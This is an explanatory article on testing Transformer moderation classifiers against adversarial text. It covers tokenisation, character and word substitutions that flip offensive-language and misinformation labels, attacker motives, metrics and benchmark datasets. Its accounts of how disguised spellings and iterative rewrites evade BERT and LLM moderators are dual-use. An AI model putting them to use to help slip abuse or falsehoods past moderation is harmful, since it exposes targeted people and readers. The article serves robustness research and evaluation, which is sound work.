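# Offensive-Language and Misinformation Detection as Tests of Transformer Robustness to Adversarial Text

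## What the two classifiers do and what adversarial text is

Offensive-language detection and misinformation detection are text classification tasks, in which a program assigns each text to one of a few fixed categories. The categories are usually "offensive" and "not offensive" in the first task, and "credible" and "not credible" in the second. Online platforms run such classifiers on users' posts, sometimes as a filter ahead of human moderators and sometimes without human review. Many of these classifiers are Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. People whose posts a classifier blocks have a reason to reword them, and researchers imitate that rewording to measure how often a small change in a text changes the classifier's decision.

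### What counts as offensive, and what counts as misinformation

Offensive language covers insults, threats, profanity and attacks on a person or group. Hate speech is the narrower category of offensive language aimed at people because of a group they belong to. "The referee is an idiot" is only offensive, while "People from Ruritania are idiots" is also hate speech because it attacks people for their nationality. Toxicity is a looser term. *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on explaining moderation decisions, uses "toxic content" to cover hate speech, cyberbullying, sexism and racism, and notes that definitions vary by platform. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) points out that they also vary by dataset. Two classifiers can therefore disagree about a post and both be correct by the labels they were trained on. Even within one dataset, the line between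 hate speech and merely offensive language is hard to draw.

Misinformation is an even broader category. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) uses the word for any content that is not credible and tests four kinds, each labelled by a different criterion. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of content | Ground for the label | Example | Can the text be true? |
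|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Evidence refutes the statement | "The town library owns no books", next to a page from its catalogue | Not if the evidence is sound |
| Unreliable source | The outlet has a record of strong bias | A notice of the library's opening hours on a hyperpartisan site | Yes |
| Propaganda | The passage persuades by emotion or fallacy | "Every real townsman loves the new library" | Yes |
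| Rumour | The information has no reliable source | "I hear the library is closing", from an anonymous account | Yes |

Only the task in the first row is about truth, and it is the only one that gives the classifier evidence to compare with the claim. A classifier for unreliable sources receives only an article and cannot look anything up, so it has to rely on the writing style typical of biased and unbiased outlets.

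### One post on its way through a classifier

A classifier built on BERT, the Transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018), first uses a tokeniser to split a post such as "That doctor is a turnip" into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. The tokeniser keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "ing". The tokeniser also places a special marker before the first word. The model then looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers, 768 in the smaller BERT) in a table and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

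These vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller BERT. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens in the post. By the last layer, the vector for "turnip" carries information about "doctor" and "is a", so it differs from the vector the same word would have in a soup recipe. Researchers call such a vector a contextual representation.

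The classifier labels the whole post using the final vector of the opening marker. A last layer of weights turns that vector into one score per category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If the scores are −0.4 for "not offensive" and 1.1 for "offensive", the probability of "offensive" is exp(1.1) / (exp(−0.4) + exp(1.1)), or about 0.82.

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which the classifier flags a post. Przybyła and colleagues give 0.5 as the typical value, and *Optimus* (2025) applies the same threshold to the toxicity probability from Perspective, Google's moderation service. The classifier flags the turnip post at 0.5, but at 0.9 it would let that post through, along with some harmless posts that the lower threshold flags by mistake.

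The weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, BERT learned to predict randomly hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles. In fine-tuning, a developer adds the last layer and adjusts all the weights using labelled posts. Devlin and colleagues note that the marker's vector does not meaningfully summarise a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. An offensive-language classifier and a misinformation classifier may therefore start as the same model and differ only in the examples and labels used to fine-tune them.

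### Other designs, and LLM moderators

BERT is an encoder-only Transformer, in which each token's vector depends on the words on both sides of it. This suits classification. Decoder-only Transformers, such as the GPT models, suit writing text one token at a time because each token's vector depends only on what precedes it. An encoder-decoder Transformer uses an encoder to represent the input and a decoder to write an output from it, as in translation. Developers can fine-tune all three types as classifiers.

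A fine-tuned classifier has its categories fixed in its weights. Mazzoni and Failla observe that the developer may need new labelled data or further training if the platform's policy changes. An LLM moderator is a general large language model that receives the rule and the post in its prompt and writes a verdict, so the developer can change the rule by editing the prompt instead. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes two forms of this prompt, one with the policy text alone and one that adds examples of posts that do and do not break the policy.

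Earlier comparisons disagree about which kind of classifier is more accurate. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reviews one study in which GPT-3.5-turbo matched and often outperformed BERT at detecting hate speech, and another in which small fine-tuned LLMs beat larger ones by 11.5% on average. OpenAI has since released a hybrid, a pair of models further trained to reason from whatever policy the user supplies, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). But OpenAI acknowledges in its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better, and that reasoning from a policy can take more time and computation.

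Written definitions also steer models less reliably than one might hope. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested decision models, a related type that takes a criterion in plain language but must choose among fixed answers. Supplying a dataset's own definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of the predictions but did not consistently improve accuracy. If LLM moderators are similarly sensitive, a robustness test measures the model and its prompt together, so the write-up should include the prompt.

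### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a classifier of any design by comparing its decisions with labels assigned by people. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are offensive and the classifier flags 25.

| True label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not offensive | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are offensive, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of offensive posts that the classifier flagged, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything.

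The scores for the harmless class are calculated the same way. Of the 75 posts that the classifier let through, 70 were harmless (precision 0.93), and there were 80 harmless posts in all (recall 0.875), which gives an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.78. It counts each class equally, however many posts the class contains, so a classifier that fails on the smaller class gets a low macro-F1 even if its accuracy is high. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right on 80 of these 100 posts, but its F1 for offensive posts would be 0 and its macro-F1 only 0.44.

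### What one changed character does

Multilingual BERT's tokeniser keeps "doctor" as a single token. When the last two letters are swapped, it splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro", while GPT-4o's tokeniser produces "doct" and "ro" (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025). The model then no longer uses the vector it learned for "doctor", but the vectors of fragments with other associations. Small typos usually have this effect. *CharBERT* (2020) reports that when one random character was removed from nouns, about 78% of them broke into completely different pieces.

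A person can easily read "doctro" or "d0ctor" by using the shape of the word and the rest of the sentence. The tokeniser has only character codes, in which the digit 0 and the letter o are unrelated, as are the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", which look identical on the screen. *Camouflage Is All You Need* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2024) describes such disguises as often unnoticeable to a human reader. This is plausible for a Cyrillic letter but less so for heavy camouflage, which the same paper describes as challenging to comprehend.

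Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, counted how many tokens changed when a tenth of the characters or words in a text were corrupted, using five families of tokeniser. One changed character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for one deleted word. The edits were random, whereas an attacker picks the character that matters, so the figures show how edits disrupt tokenisation but give little indication of how often an attack would work.

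Studies differ on how much of the harm comes from broken tokens. *Local Structure Matters Most* (2021) repeated its scrambled-text experiments with character-level models, found the same pattern of losses, and concluded that broken tokens were not the main cause. Tao and colleagues attribute more of the harm to tokenisation. With a tenth of the characters replaced, their character-level model kept 70% of its score on clean text in a sentence-similarity task, compared with 49 to 55% for models with ordinary tokenisers. The character-level model still lost 30%, so both findings could be true.

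*TokSuite* provides similar evidence. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenisers and tested them on easy multiple-choice questions, not moderation tasks. The model that worked on single bytes lost 4% of its accuracy to English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average loss of 11%. On letters in decorative Unicode styles it lost 53%, no better than average, even though it had no multi-byte tokens to break. The model that first converted such letters back to plain ones lost 11%. A disguise can evidently reduce accuracy by using characters that were rare in a model's training data, and cleaning up the input can then help more than a finer tokeniser. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that larger language models handle typing errors better but are still affected by them.

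### The definition of an adversarial example

Write x for a text, y for its true label and f for the classifier, so that f(x) is the classifier's answer. An altered text x* is an adversarial example if three things hold:

- f(x) = y: the classifier was right about the original;
- f(x*) ≠ y: it is wrong about the altered text;
- the true label of x* is still y.

The model under attack is called the victim classifier. Suppose changing "turnip" to "turn1p" in "That doctor is a turnip" lowers its probability of "offensive" from 0.82 to 0.40, which is below the 0.5 threshold. The post is still an insult, and all three conditions hold.

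A computer can check the first two conditions by running the classifier. The third needs a judgement about language, and it is much harder to meet in text than in images. An attacker can change thousands of pixels in a photograph of a panda so slightly that a viewer barely notices and still sees a panda. Przybyła and colleagues point out that text has no equivalent of imperceptible noise. The smallest edit is a whole character, and one character can reverse the meaning, as when "You are a zero" becomes "You are a hero" or "The bridge is not safe" becomes "The bridge is now safe". A classifier that changes its answer on the first pair is correct, and a test that counts the change as a successful attack understates the classifier's robustness.

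Replacing words raises the same doubt in a subtler form. Przybyła and colleagues report a case in which an attack program tried 26 variants of a sentence containing propaganda before it found one that worked, replacing "Despite the hysteria of the left" with "Given the hysteria of the left". The classifier under attack, an older recurrent network, rated the original 95% likely to contain propaganda and the altered version 55% likely to contain none. The swap muddles the sentence's logic, but the loaded word "hysteria" remains, so the propaganda label plausibly still applies. The definition requires the same label, but researchers use "the same meaning" as a stricter substitute because they can estimate it automatically.

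The stand-in works less well for articles labelled by their source. Suppose someone rewrites a hyperpartisan outlet's article in neutral prose and keeps every fact. The article's label is still "not credible" because the outlet has not changed, but the partisan style that the classifier relied on is gone. If the classifier now labels the article credible, that is an error by the formal definition, though a human editor who saw only the rewritten article might well make the same one.

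## Why these two tasks are used to test robustness

An adversarial example matters in practice only if someone has a reason to write it. Nobody gains much from making a newspaper's topic classifier file a football report under business, yet the only earlier reusable benchmark that Przybyła and colleagues knew of used topic and sentiment classification. People who post offensive content or misinformation want readers to see it, and platforms want to stop it, so a test on either task imitates a conflict that already exists.

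Email spam supplied the precedent. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, recount how simple word-based filters worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. They modelled filtering as a game in which a spammer changes a message x into x* only if

cost of changing x into x* < value of getting through − value of being caught.

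Suppose a message is worth 5 to its sender if it arrives and −1 if the filter stops it. The sender will accept any disguise for which the effort and the damage to the message total less than 6. Damage counts because, as Dalvi and colleagues note, a spammer will not alter an email so far that it no longer helps to sell the product.

Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* proposed spam as a test problem for data mining in general, partly because researchers could easily collect and share it, while companies kept their fraud records private. Public collections of labelled tweets and news articles offer a similar practical advantage today.

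### Motive and opportunity

*On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) observes that there is so much offensive language online that platforms increasingly rely on classifiers to find it before anyone complains. If a classifier blocks a post, the post's author has a motive to reword it.

Przybyła and colleagues argue that the author of non-credible content can experiment with the filter to find its weaknesses. Even an unskilled author benefits from repeated attempts. If each rewording independently has a 20% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An author who learns from each refusal would do better, while a platform that suspends repeat offenders would limit the number of attempts.

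The least certain part of the argument is how much opportunity real authors have to test their texts against a platform's classifier. The tests of Przybyła and colleagues allow unlimited queries (submissions of a text to the classifier) and return a numerical score for each, although the researchers concede that platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their automated moderation. Rusert and colleagues assume an attacker with less access, who prepares texts on a surrogate classifier, a stand-in for the platform's own, and never sees how the platform's classifier responds. Spam research also moved to weaker assumptions about attackers. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a filter perfectly and showed how an attacker could learn enough to evade it, though their method was for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than Transformers.

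The reworded text must also still insult or mislead its readers, which limits the words an attacker can use. Rusert and colleagues point out that ordinary synonyms tend to replace an offensive word with a milder one. Changing "The referee is an idiot" to "The referee is mistaken" would get it past a filter, but the insult would be lost. False reports can be easier to reword. Przybyła and colleagues give the example of an alarming headline about radioactive dust, which could cause the same panic after "approaching" is changed to "coming".

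Rusert and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 50 tweets that their program had altered, with three people judging each tweet and the majority view taken. The workers found 70% of the altered tweets easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals. They judged that 62% of the altered tweets kept the same meaning and another 34% kept part of it. The sample is small and covers one attack, but it suggests that altered texts usually remain readable and that a sizeable minority lose some of their meaning.

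There is also evidence that real users disguise posts to evade moderation. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, collected 5,002 disguised posts from Chinese e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms. All had escaped moderation until other users reported them. Because the collection contains only successful evasions, it cannot show how common evasion is or how often it fails. It includes gambling, spam and advertising as well as abuse. Huertas-García and colleagues write that numerous attacks have compromised moderation systems, but they cite a review of fake-news research rather than particular incidents.

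If these steps hold, a classifier's accuracy on ordinary posts overstates the protection it gives. Przybyła and colleagues object that the usual accuracy figures do not measure how easily someone can produce variants of a malicious text that evade detection. Dalvi and colleagues had made the related point that deploying a spam filter changes the messages it receives. Spammers change their wording in response to the filter, whereas topics and slang drift over time regardless of it, and training on more recent messages does not by itself prepare the filter for the spammers' next change.

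### What the two kinds of error cost

A robustness test usually reports how often an attack succeeds. The effect on a platform also depends on how many authors reword their posts and how rare offensive posts are. For example, a hypothetical platform receives one million posts a day, of which 1%, or 10,000, are offensive. Its classifier catches 90% of the offensive posts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, and the platform removes every flagged post.

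Now suppose that a quarter of the offensive authors disguise their posts and that the classifier catches only one in ten of the disguised posts. It still catches 6,750 of the 7,500 ordinary offensive posts, but only 250 of the 2,500 disguised ones, so recall falls from 90% to 70%. The platform might respond by lowering the threshold at which it removes a post. In the last row of the table, the lower threshold raises recall to 85%, but it also raises the share of harmless posts removed to 2%.

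| Invented situation | Recall | Offensive posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguised posts | 90% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 65% | 99.4% |
| Some disguised posts | 70% | 3,000 | 4,950 | 59% | 99.2% |
| Some disguised posts, lower threshold | 85% | 1,500 | 19,800 | 30% | 97.9% |

The number of missed posts triples between the first two rows, yet accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Because only 1% of the posts are offensive, a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.0%, more than the classifier in the last row.

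Lowering the threshold catches 1,500 more offensive posts but removes 14,850 more harmless ones, or about ten for each extra offensive post caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. For email, Fawcett considered losing a legitimate message usually far worse than letting spam through, and used a ratio of ten to one as an illustration. On this platform, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if the reverse is true and a missed post does about ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal. That is plausible for a threat of violence but hard to defend for mild profanity, so a single threshold for everything labeled offensive in a dataset will be wrong for some of it.

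Wrongful removals tend to look like a smaller problem in research datasets than on a real platform, because so many of the datasets' posts are offensive. In one test set that Rusert and colleagues used, 240 of 860 tweets were offensive, or 28%. A classifier with the same 90% recall and 0.5% rate of false flags would have a precision of about 99% on those tweets, compared with 65% on the imagined platform. Predicting how a defence would perform in service requires recalculating its precision for the share of offensive posts that the platform receives.

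### Objections to the two tasks as test cases

People disagree about which posts are offensive, and some labels in the datasets are wrong. When the original label is doubtful, so is the claim that the altered text keeps it. Researchers usually treat similar meaning as a sign that the label is unchanged, but this can also fail. In one fact-checking example from Przybyła and colleagues, the attack changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987. The evidence supports the original claim but contradicts the altered one, so a classifier is right to change its answer from credible to not credible.

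Disagreement about what counts as offensive matters less when a test compares each altered text with its own original. Two people who disagree about whether "That doctor is a turnip" is offensive can still agree that "That doctor is a turn1p" is exactly as offensive. This comparison works well when an attack lightly disguises words, but much less well when it replaces them. Rusert and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the readability and meaning of altered tweets, but not whether the tweets were still offensive. If a test replaces words, annotators therefore need to relabel a sample of its successful attacks under the original instructions.

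The second objection, which applies mainly to misinformation, is that wording seems to be the wrong thing to attack if the label depends on the outlet or on evidence. A platform can see which website a link leads to, so it doesn't need to guess the outlet from the prose. Przybyła and colleagues reply that an attacker may control more than the article. A rumour classifier also reads other users' replies, which an attacker can post from anonymous accounts, and fact-checking evidence often comes from Wikipedia, which vandals edit. This answers the objection for rumours, but is less convincing for fact-checking, where the attacker would have to change a public page and hope that nobody restored it.

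The objection is stronger for articles labelled by their source. A style-based classifier is useful mainly when the outlet is new or unknown, so testing one has little relevance to a platform that blocks known outlets by name. Offensive language is the cleaner test case in this respect because the offence is usually in the words the classifier reads.

Finally, platforms rely on more than text. They can also use user reports, human moderators' decisions, and account signals such as age or past violations. To build their attack, Rusert and colleagues gathered 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that any of their offensive-language classifiers flagged. They expected the remaining 8.5 million to include offensive tweets that users or moderators had caught and the classifiers had missed, though they acknowledge that some tweets were deleted for other reasons.

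These safeguards help with different errors. Suppose a moderator on the imagined platform needs 30 seconds per post. Reading all one million posts would take more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts a day, while reading the 11,950 that the classifier flags in the second row of the table would take about 12. Moderators can therefore correct many wrongful flags, but they never see the 3,000 offensive posts that the classifier missed unless something else alerts them. User reports can do that, but only after people have read the post. Account signals can help earlier, but they are of little use for a first offence from a new account, which has little history.

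A test on text alone therefore measures one part of a moderation system. It shows how much work the other parts would have to take over if users disguised their posts, but not how much harmful material would stay online. Przybyła and colleagues recommend using classifiers to set priorities for human moderators, not to make final decisions. They add that many altered texts look odd enough for a person to spot the manipulation. Human review would make the lower threshold in the table easier to defend, since it would require about 30 shifts of reading a day instead of causing 19,800 wrongful removals.

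### The legal and platform setting in 2025 and 2026

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online services have had to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year since 17 February 2024, according to the European Commission. The report should include the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. Article 15 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", but exempts micro and small enterprises unless they run a very large platform.

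Under that wording, the imagined platform in the table could report an accuracy of 99.2% while missing three in ten offensive posts. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation is accurate, and that the case for leaving out precision and recall is increasingly weak. He expects those figures to emerge, if at all, through closer scrutiny of the largest platforms and search engines rather than through the routine reports. Article 15 also does not mention disguised posts, so a platform could satisfy its wording with figures for ordinary posts alone.

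The reports have become more uniform since then. A common template has applied since 1 July 2025, with the first reports using it due at the beginning of 2026. It includes a section on automated moderation and indicators of its accuracy, but platforms may still fill in the same headings differently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic evaluation of data quality under the new rules. It covers the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, and its title suggests that the harmonization is disordered. For now, the public figures cannot replace a robustness test and are of little use for checking the results of one.

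Policy in the United States has moved in a different direction. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking on Facebook and Instagram there and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to posts. A note adds context but leaves the post up, so someone who expects only a note has less reason to hide a false claim from a classifier than someone who expects the platform to remove the post or show it to fewer people. The argument from motive is therefore weaker for misinformation on Meta's American services than it was when Przybyła and colleagues began their work in 2023. It still applies wherever a platform restricts false content, and the change does not affect the motive to disguise insults and threats.

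Jian and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, write that moderation has gradually shifted from BERT-based filters to LLM moderators, but they do not say how many platforms have switched or how much traffic the newer models handle. The shift makes results for BERT less representative of current systems, but people whose posts are blocked still have just as much reason to reword them. When Jian and colleagues let an attack program revise its texts over twelve rounds, most of the texts got past leading commercial models.

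## Choosing the datasets

Researchers usually test a classifier's robustness by altering texts from a public dataset, and the choice of dataset affects the scores even on unaltered text. Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues (2020), in *SOLID*, fine-tuned BERT on tweets from the OLID dataset. The model's macro-F1 was 0.82 on OLID's test tweets and 0.92 on those of a newer dataset, SOLID, although both datasets use the same definition of offensive language. They attribute part of the difference to SOLID having more easy tweets. An attacker who starts from those tweets has more correct predictions to overturn, and the model is probably more confident in them.

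### Offensive-language datasets

| Dataset | One item | Who or what assigned the labels | Size | Offensive or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | English tweet found by keyword search | Two or three crowdworkers per tweet | 13,240 training, 860 test | 33% of training, 28% of test |
| SOLID | English tweet containing a very common word | Four models for training; people for part of the test set | 9,089,140 training, 5,993 test | 16% of training, 50% of test |
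| HateCheck | Short sentence written to test one ability | The researchers, with five annotators checking each case | 3,728, all for testing | 69% |
| DynaHate | Text written to trick a model | Trained annotators | About 40,000 | 54% |

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) explain how they built the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*. Most tweets are harmless, so they searched for phrases that often occur in insults, such as "you are", and for political terms such as "gun control". They aimed for about 30% of the tweets to be offensive, and took half of the dataset from the political searches.

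OLID counts a tweet as offensive if it contains an insult, a threat or any profanity, even profanity aimed at no one. The crowdworkers also recorded whom the offence was aimed at. Of the 240 offensive test tweets, 100 target an individual, 78 a group and 35 something else, such as an organisation, while 27 are untargeted swearing. OLID therefore suits questions about insults and swearing in general, but it is a weak basis for claims about hate speech, since at most the 78 test tweets aimed at groups are relevant.

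OLID's main advantage is that researchers have built so many classifiers with it. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports that 115 teams submitted results to OffensEval 2019, a competition that used the dataset. Sharing a dataset makes classifiers easy to compare but can complicate a test of transfer, in which an attacker prepares texts on one model and submits them to another. Three of the five classifiers that Rusert and colleagues attacked were OffensEval 2019 entries, designed for the same training tweets. A platform's classifier trained on private data may have different weaknesses, so a text that transfers between two OLID classifiers may not transfer to it.

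SOLID, the Semi-Supervised Offensive Language Identification Dataset, is far larger than OLID because models labelled its training tweets. Rosenthal and colleagues collected tweets containing common words such as "the" and "of", to avoid OLID's dependence on search terms. They trained four models on OLID, including BERT and a simple word-frequency model, and used each to estimate how likely a tweet was to be offensive. For each tweet, SOLID records the average of the four estimates and their standard deviation, which is large when the models disagree.

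Anyone who trains on SOLID has to turn these averages into labels. Rosenthal and colleagues labelled tweets offensive if their average was above 0.70 and harmless if it was below 0.20, and dropped those in between. *XD at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) quotes an entry, "a combination of innocence and corruption", with an average of 0.691. A cut-off of 0.5 would make this harmless phrase a training example of offensive language. Two classifiers trained on SOLID might share such mistakes, which would help an attack transfer between them.

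People labelled 3,493 of the 5,993 tweets in the SOLID test set, and models had confidently rated the other 2,500 harmless. OffensEval 2020 used a different selection of 3,897 tweets, 1,090 of them offensive. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that this selection also includes 2,500 harmless tweets that nobody checked. People assigned every offensive label in both test sets, so either set can be used to measure how often disguised offences go undetected. Neither is good for measuring wrongful flags, because the unchecked tweets were included for being easy for models to classify, and they make up 84% of the harmless tweets in the larger set and 89% in the smaller.

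The best classifiers also score almost the same on the unaltered OffensEval 2020 tweets. The top 59 teams all had a macro-F1 between 0.90 and 0.92. A robustness test might reveal larger differences among their classifiers.

The Jigsaw data come from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a machine-learning competition on Kaggle. Jigsaw is the Google unit behind Perspective. The data are Wikipedia comments with six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The share of offensive comments depends on which labels a study counts as offensive, so a write-up needs to state those labels and the number of comments in each class. Results on these comments may not carry over to tweets. Some OffensEval 2020 teams added the Jigsaw comments to their training data, so anyone using them to attack a ready-made classifier should first check what its developers trained it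 on.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies functional testing, a method from software engineering in which each group of test cases examines one ability. The researchers chose 29 abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, as "I love Ruritanians" resembles "I hate Ruritanians".

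Five of the 29 tests, 760 cases in total, use altered spellings: swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces, added spaces, and digits or symbols in place of letters. Two BERT classifiers recognised 89% and 91% of the plainest statements of hatred, but only 48% and 44% of the hateful sentences with substituted characters. Perspective recognised 99% of the plain statements and 68% of the substituted ones. The two tests contain 140 and 173 cases, so they can't be the same sentences in two spellings, and some of the gap may come from differences in wording.

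All five of HateCheck's spelling tests contain only hateful sentences. A classifier that flagged every misspelled post would get them all right, so a researcher who uses them to judge a defence should add harmless sentences with the same misspellings. Results on harmless sentences alone can also be misleading. In HateCheck's other tests, the commercial classifier SiftNinja was right about every neutral statement that mentioned a protected group, but it flagged very little overall and caught only 8% of the plainest hatred.

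HateCheck also uses a narrower label than OLID. It has 65 cases of abuse aimed at an individual and 100 of harmless swearing, all labelled non-hateful. A classifier trained on OLID should flag most of these because they meet OLID's definition of offensive language, but each flag would count as an error on HateCheck. An evaluation of general offensive-language detection needs to leave these cases out or report them separately.

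DynaHate contains texts that people wrote to fool a model. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes how trained annotators created the entries over four rounds, with models trained on the data as it grew. Models trained on later rounds were harder for the annotators to trick and did better on HateCheck. About 15,000 of the entries are altered texts, which the paper calls challenging perturbations. A tester has to check that an entry and its altered version have the same correct label before treating the pair as an attack.

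DynaHate's annotators were trying to fool the models of 2020, and a newer classifier may fail on different texts. Jian and colleagues add that a fixed collection such as DynaHate can test whether a classifier recognises known evasions, but not whether it withstands an attacker who reacts to its answers. They therefore built EvoHarmBench around repeated rewriting.

### Misinformation datasets

Przybyła and colleagues assembled four existing datasets into a benchmark called BODEGA and set aside about 400 texts from each for attack programs to alter. Constraint is a separate collection of 10,700 posts and articles about COVID-19. The table shows the share of non-credible texts in each dataset as a whole.

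| Dataset | One item | Who or what assigned the labels | Training texts | Texts to attack | Not credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Post or article about COVID-19 | Human annotators | 6,420 | Part of the other 4,280 | Reported as balanced |
| Hyperpartisan news (BODEGA) | News article | Journalists, who rated the whole outlet | 60,235 | 400 | 50% |
| Propaganda (BODEGA) | Sentence from a news article | Professional annotators, who marked passages | 12,675 | 416 | 29% |
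| FEVER (BODEGA) | Claim with evidence from Wikipedia | People, who compared claim and evidence | 172,763 | 405 | 51% |
| Rumours (BODEGA) | Twitter post with its replies | Experts for the core threads; text similarity for the rest | 8,694 | 415 | 33% |

Huertas-García and colleagues used Constraint alongside OLID and describe both as balanced between their two classes. This description cannot be right for OLID, because half of their 11,886 training tweets is 5,943, and OLID has only 4,640 offensive tweets in total. Studies that use Constraint should therefore recount the examples in each class. Constraint can be used to test whether disguising the text hides false news about the pandemic from a classifier trained on the same subject.

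For the hyperpartisan news, journalists at BuzzFeed and Media Bias/Fact Check judged the political bias of whole websites, and every article took its site's label. Przybyła and colleagues used a tenth of the training articles from a 2019 competition and treated left-wing and right-wing bias alike. An attack on this set tests whether small edits can hide the style of a partisan outlet, not whether the classifier can recognise a false statement.

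The propaganda set began as 371 newspaper articles from a 2020 competition. Professional annotators marked the passages that used any of 14 techniques, such as name-calling and flag-waving. For BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues split the articles into sentences and labelled a sentence non-credible if any part of it overlapped a marked passage, so one loaded word can decide the label. Suppose the annotators marked only "glorious" in "The glorious new library opens on Monday". An attack that replaces "glorious" with "large" may change the classifier's prediction, but it also removes the propaganda, so the new prediction is correct. For this set, a tester needs to know whether the attack changed the marked passage or the words around it.

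FEVER is a fact-checking competition whose organisers paired one-sentence claims with sentences from Wikipedia. The original data have three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. BODEGA keeps only the first two so that every task has two classes. This is a problem when an attack changes a claim's meaning. If a program changes "The town library owns no books" to "The town librarian owns no books", a page from the library's catalogue no longer refutes the claim, and the correct label becomes "insufficient", which the classifier cannot give.

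The rumour threads concern six events from 2013 to 2015, including the Boston Marathon bombing and the Germanwings plane crash. Experts labelled a core set of threads, and the dataset's makers then automatically added others with similar wording, so the training set is probably less varied than its size suggests. Przybyła and colleagues kept all the threads about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* out of training and used them for the attack texts. The classifier therefore has to classify threads about an event it was not trained on, as classifiers in real use often must. But because the attack texts all concern one event, the results may partly depend on the particular features of that event.

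*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition for attack programs that later added a small fifth set to these four. The set has 1,130 tweets for training and 595 to attack, and the classifier must decide whether a tweet supports a known false claim about COVID-19. About 43% of the tweets do. The other class contains tweets that contradict the claim, question it or are unrelated to it.

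### Keyword and style cues

A classifier can score well by recognising a few telltale words. Rosenthal and colleagues tested this by labelling a tweet offensive if it contained any of 22 curse words. On the easy tweets in SOLID, where the models had been confident, this list had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.98 for BERT. On the hard tweets, the list scored 0.58 and BERT 0.57. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that BERT was probably relying too heavily on curse words. OLID has a similar weakness. In a study by Rusert and colleagues, a plain word list caught 54% of its offensive test tweets, while the four other classifiers caught 61% to 69%.

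If a classifier's answer depends on one word, an attacker needs to disguise only that word. A high attack success rate on curse-word tweets is valid for those tweets, but it is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on posts that insult someone without swearing. Reporting results separately for SOLID's easy and hard tweets would show how much the success rate differs. The hard group is large enough for this, since it includes 670 offensive tweets that BERT and the other three models all flagged correctly.

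Cues can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. In HateCheck, one of the BERT classifiers correctly classified only 21% of neutral statements that mentioned a protected group as non-hateful. It seems to have treated the group's name as a sign of hatred. If an attacker disguised the hateful words in a post but left the name alone, such a classifier might still flag the post because of the name. Any test of hate speech detection should therefore include harmless sentences that mention the same groups, to reveal whether a classifier relies on their names.

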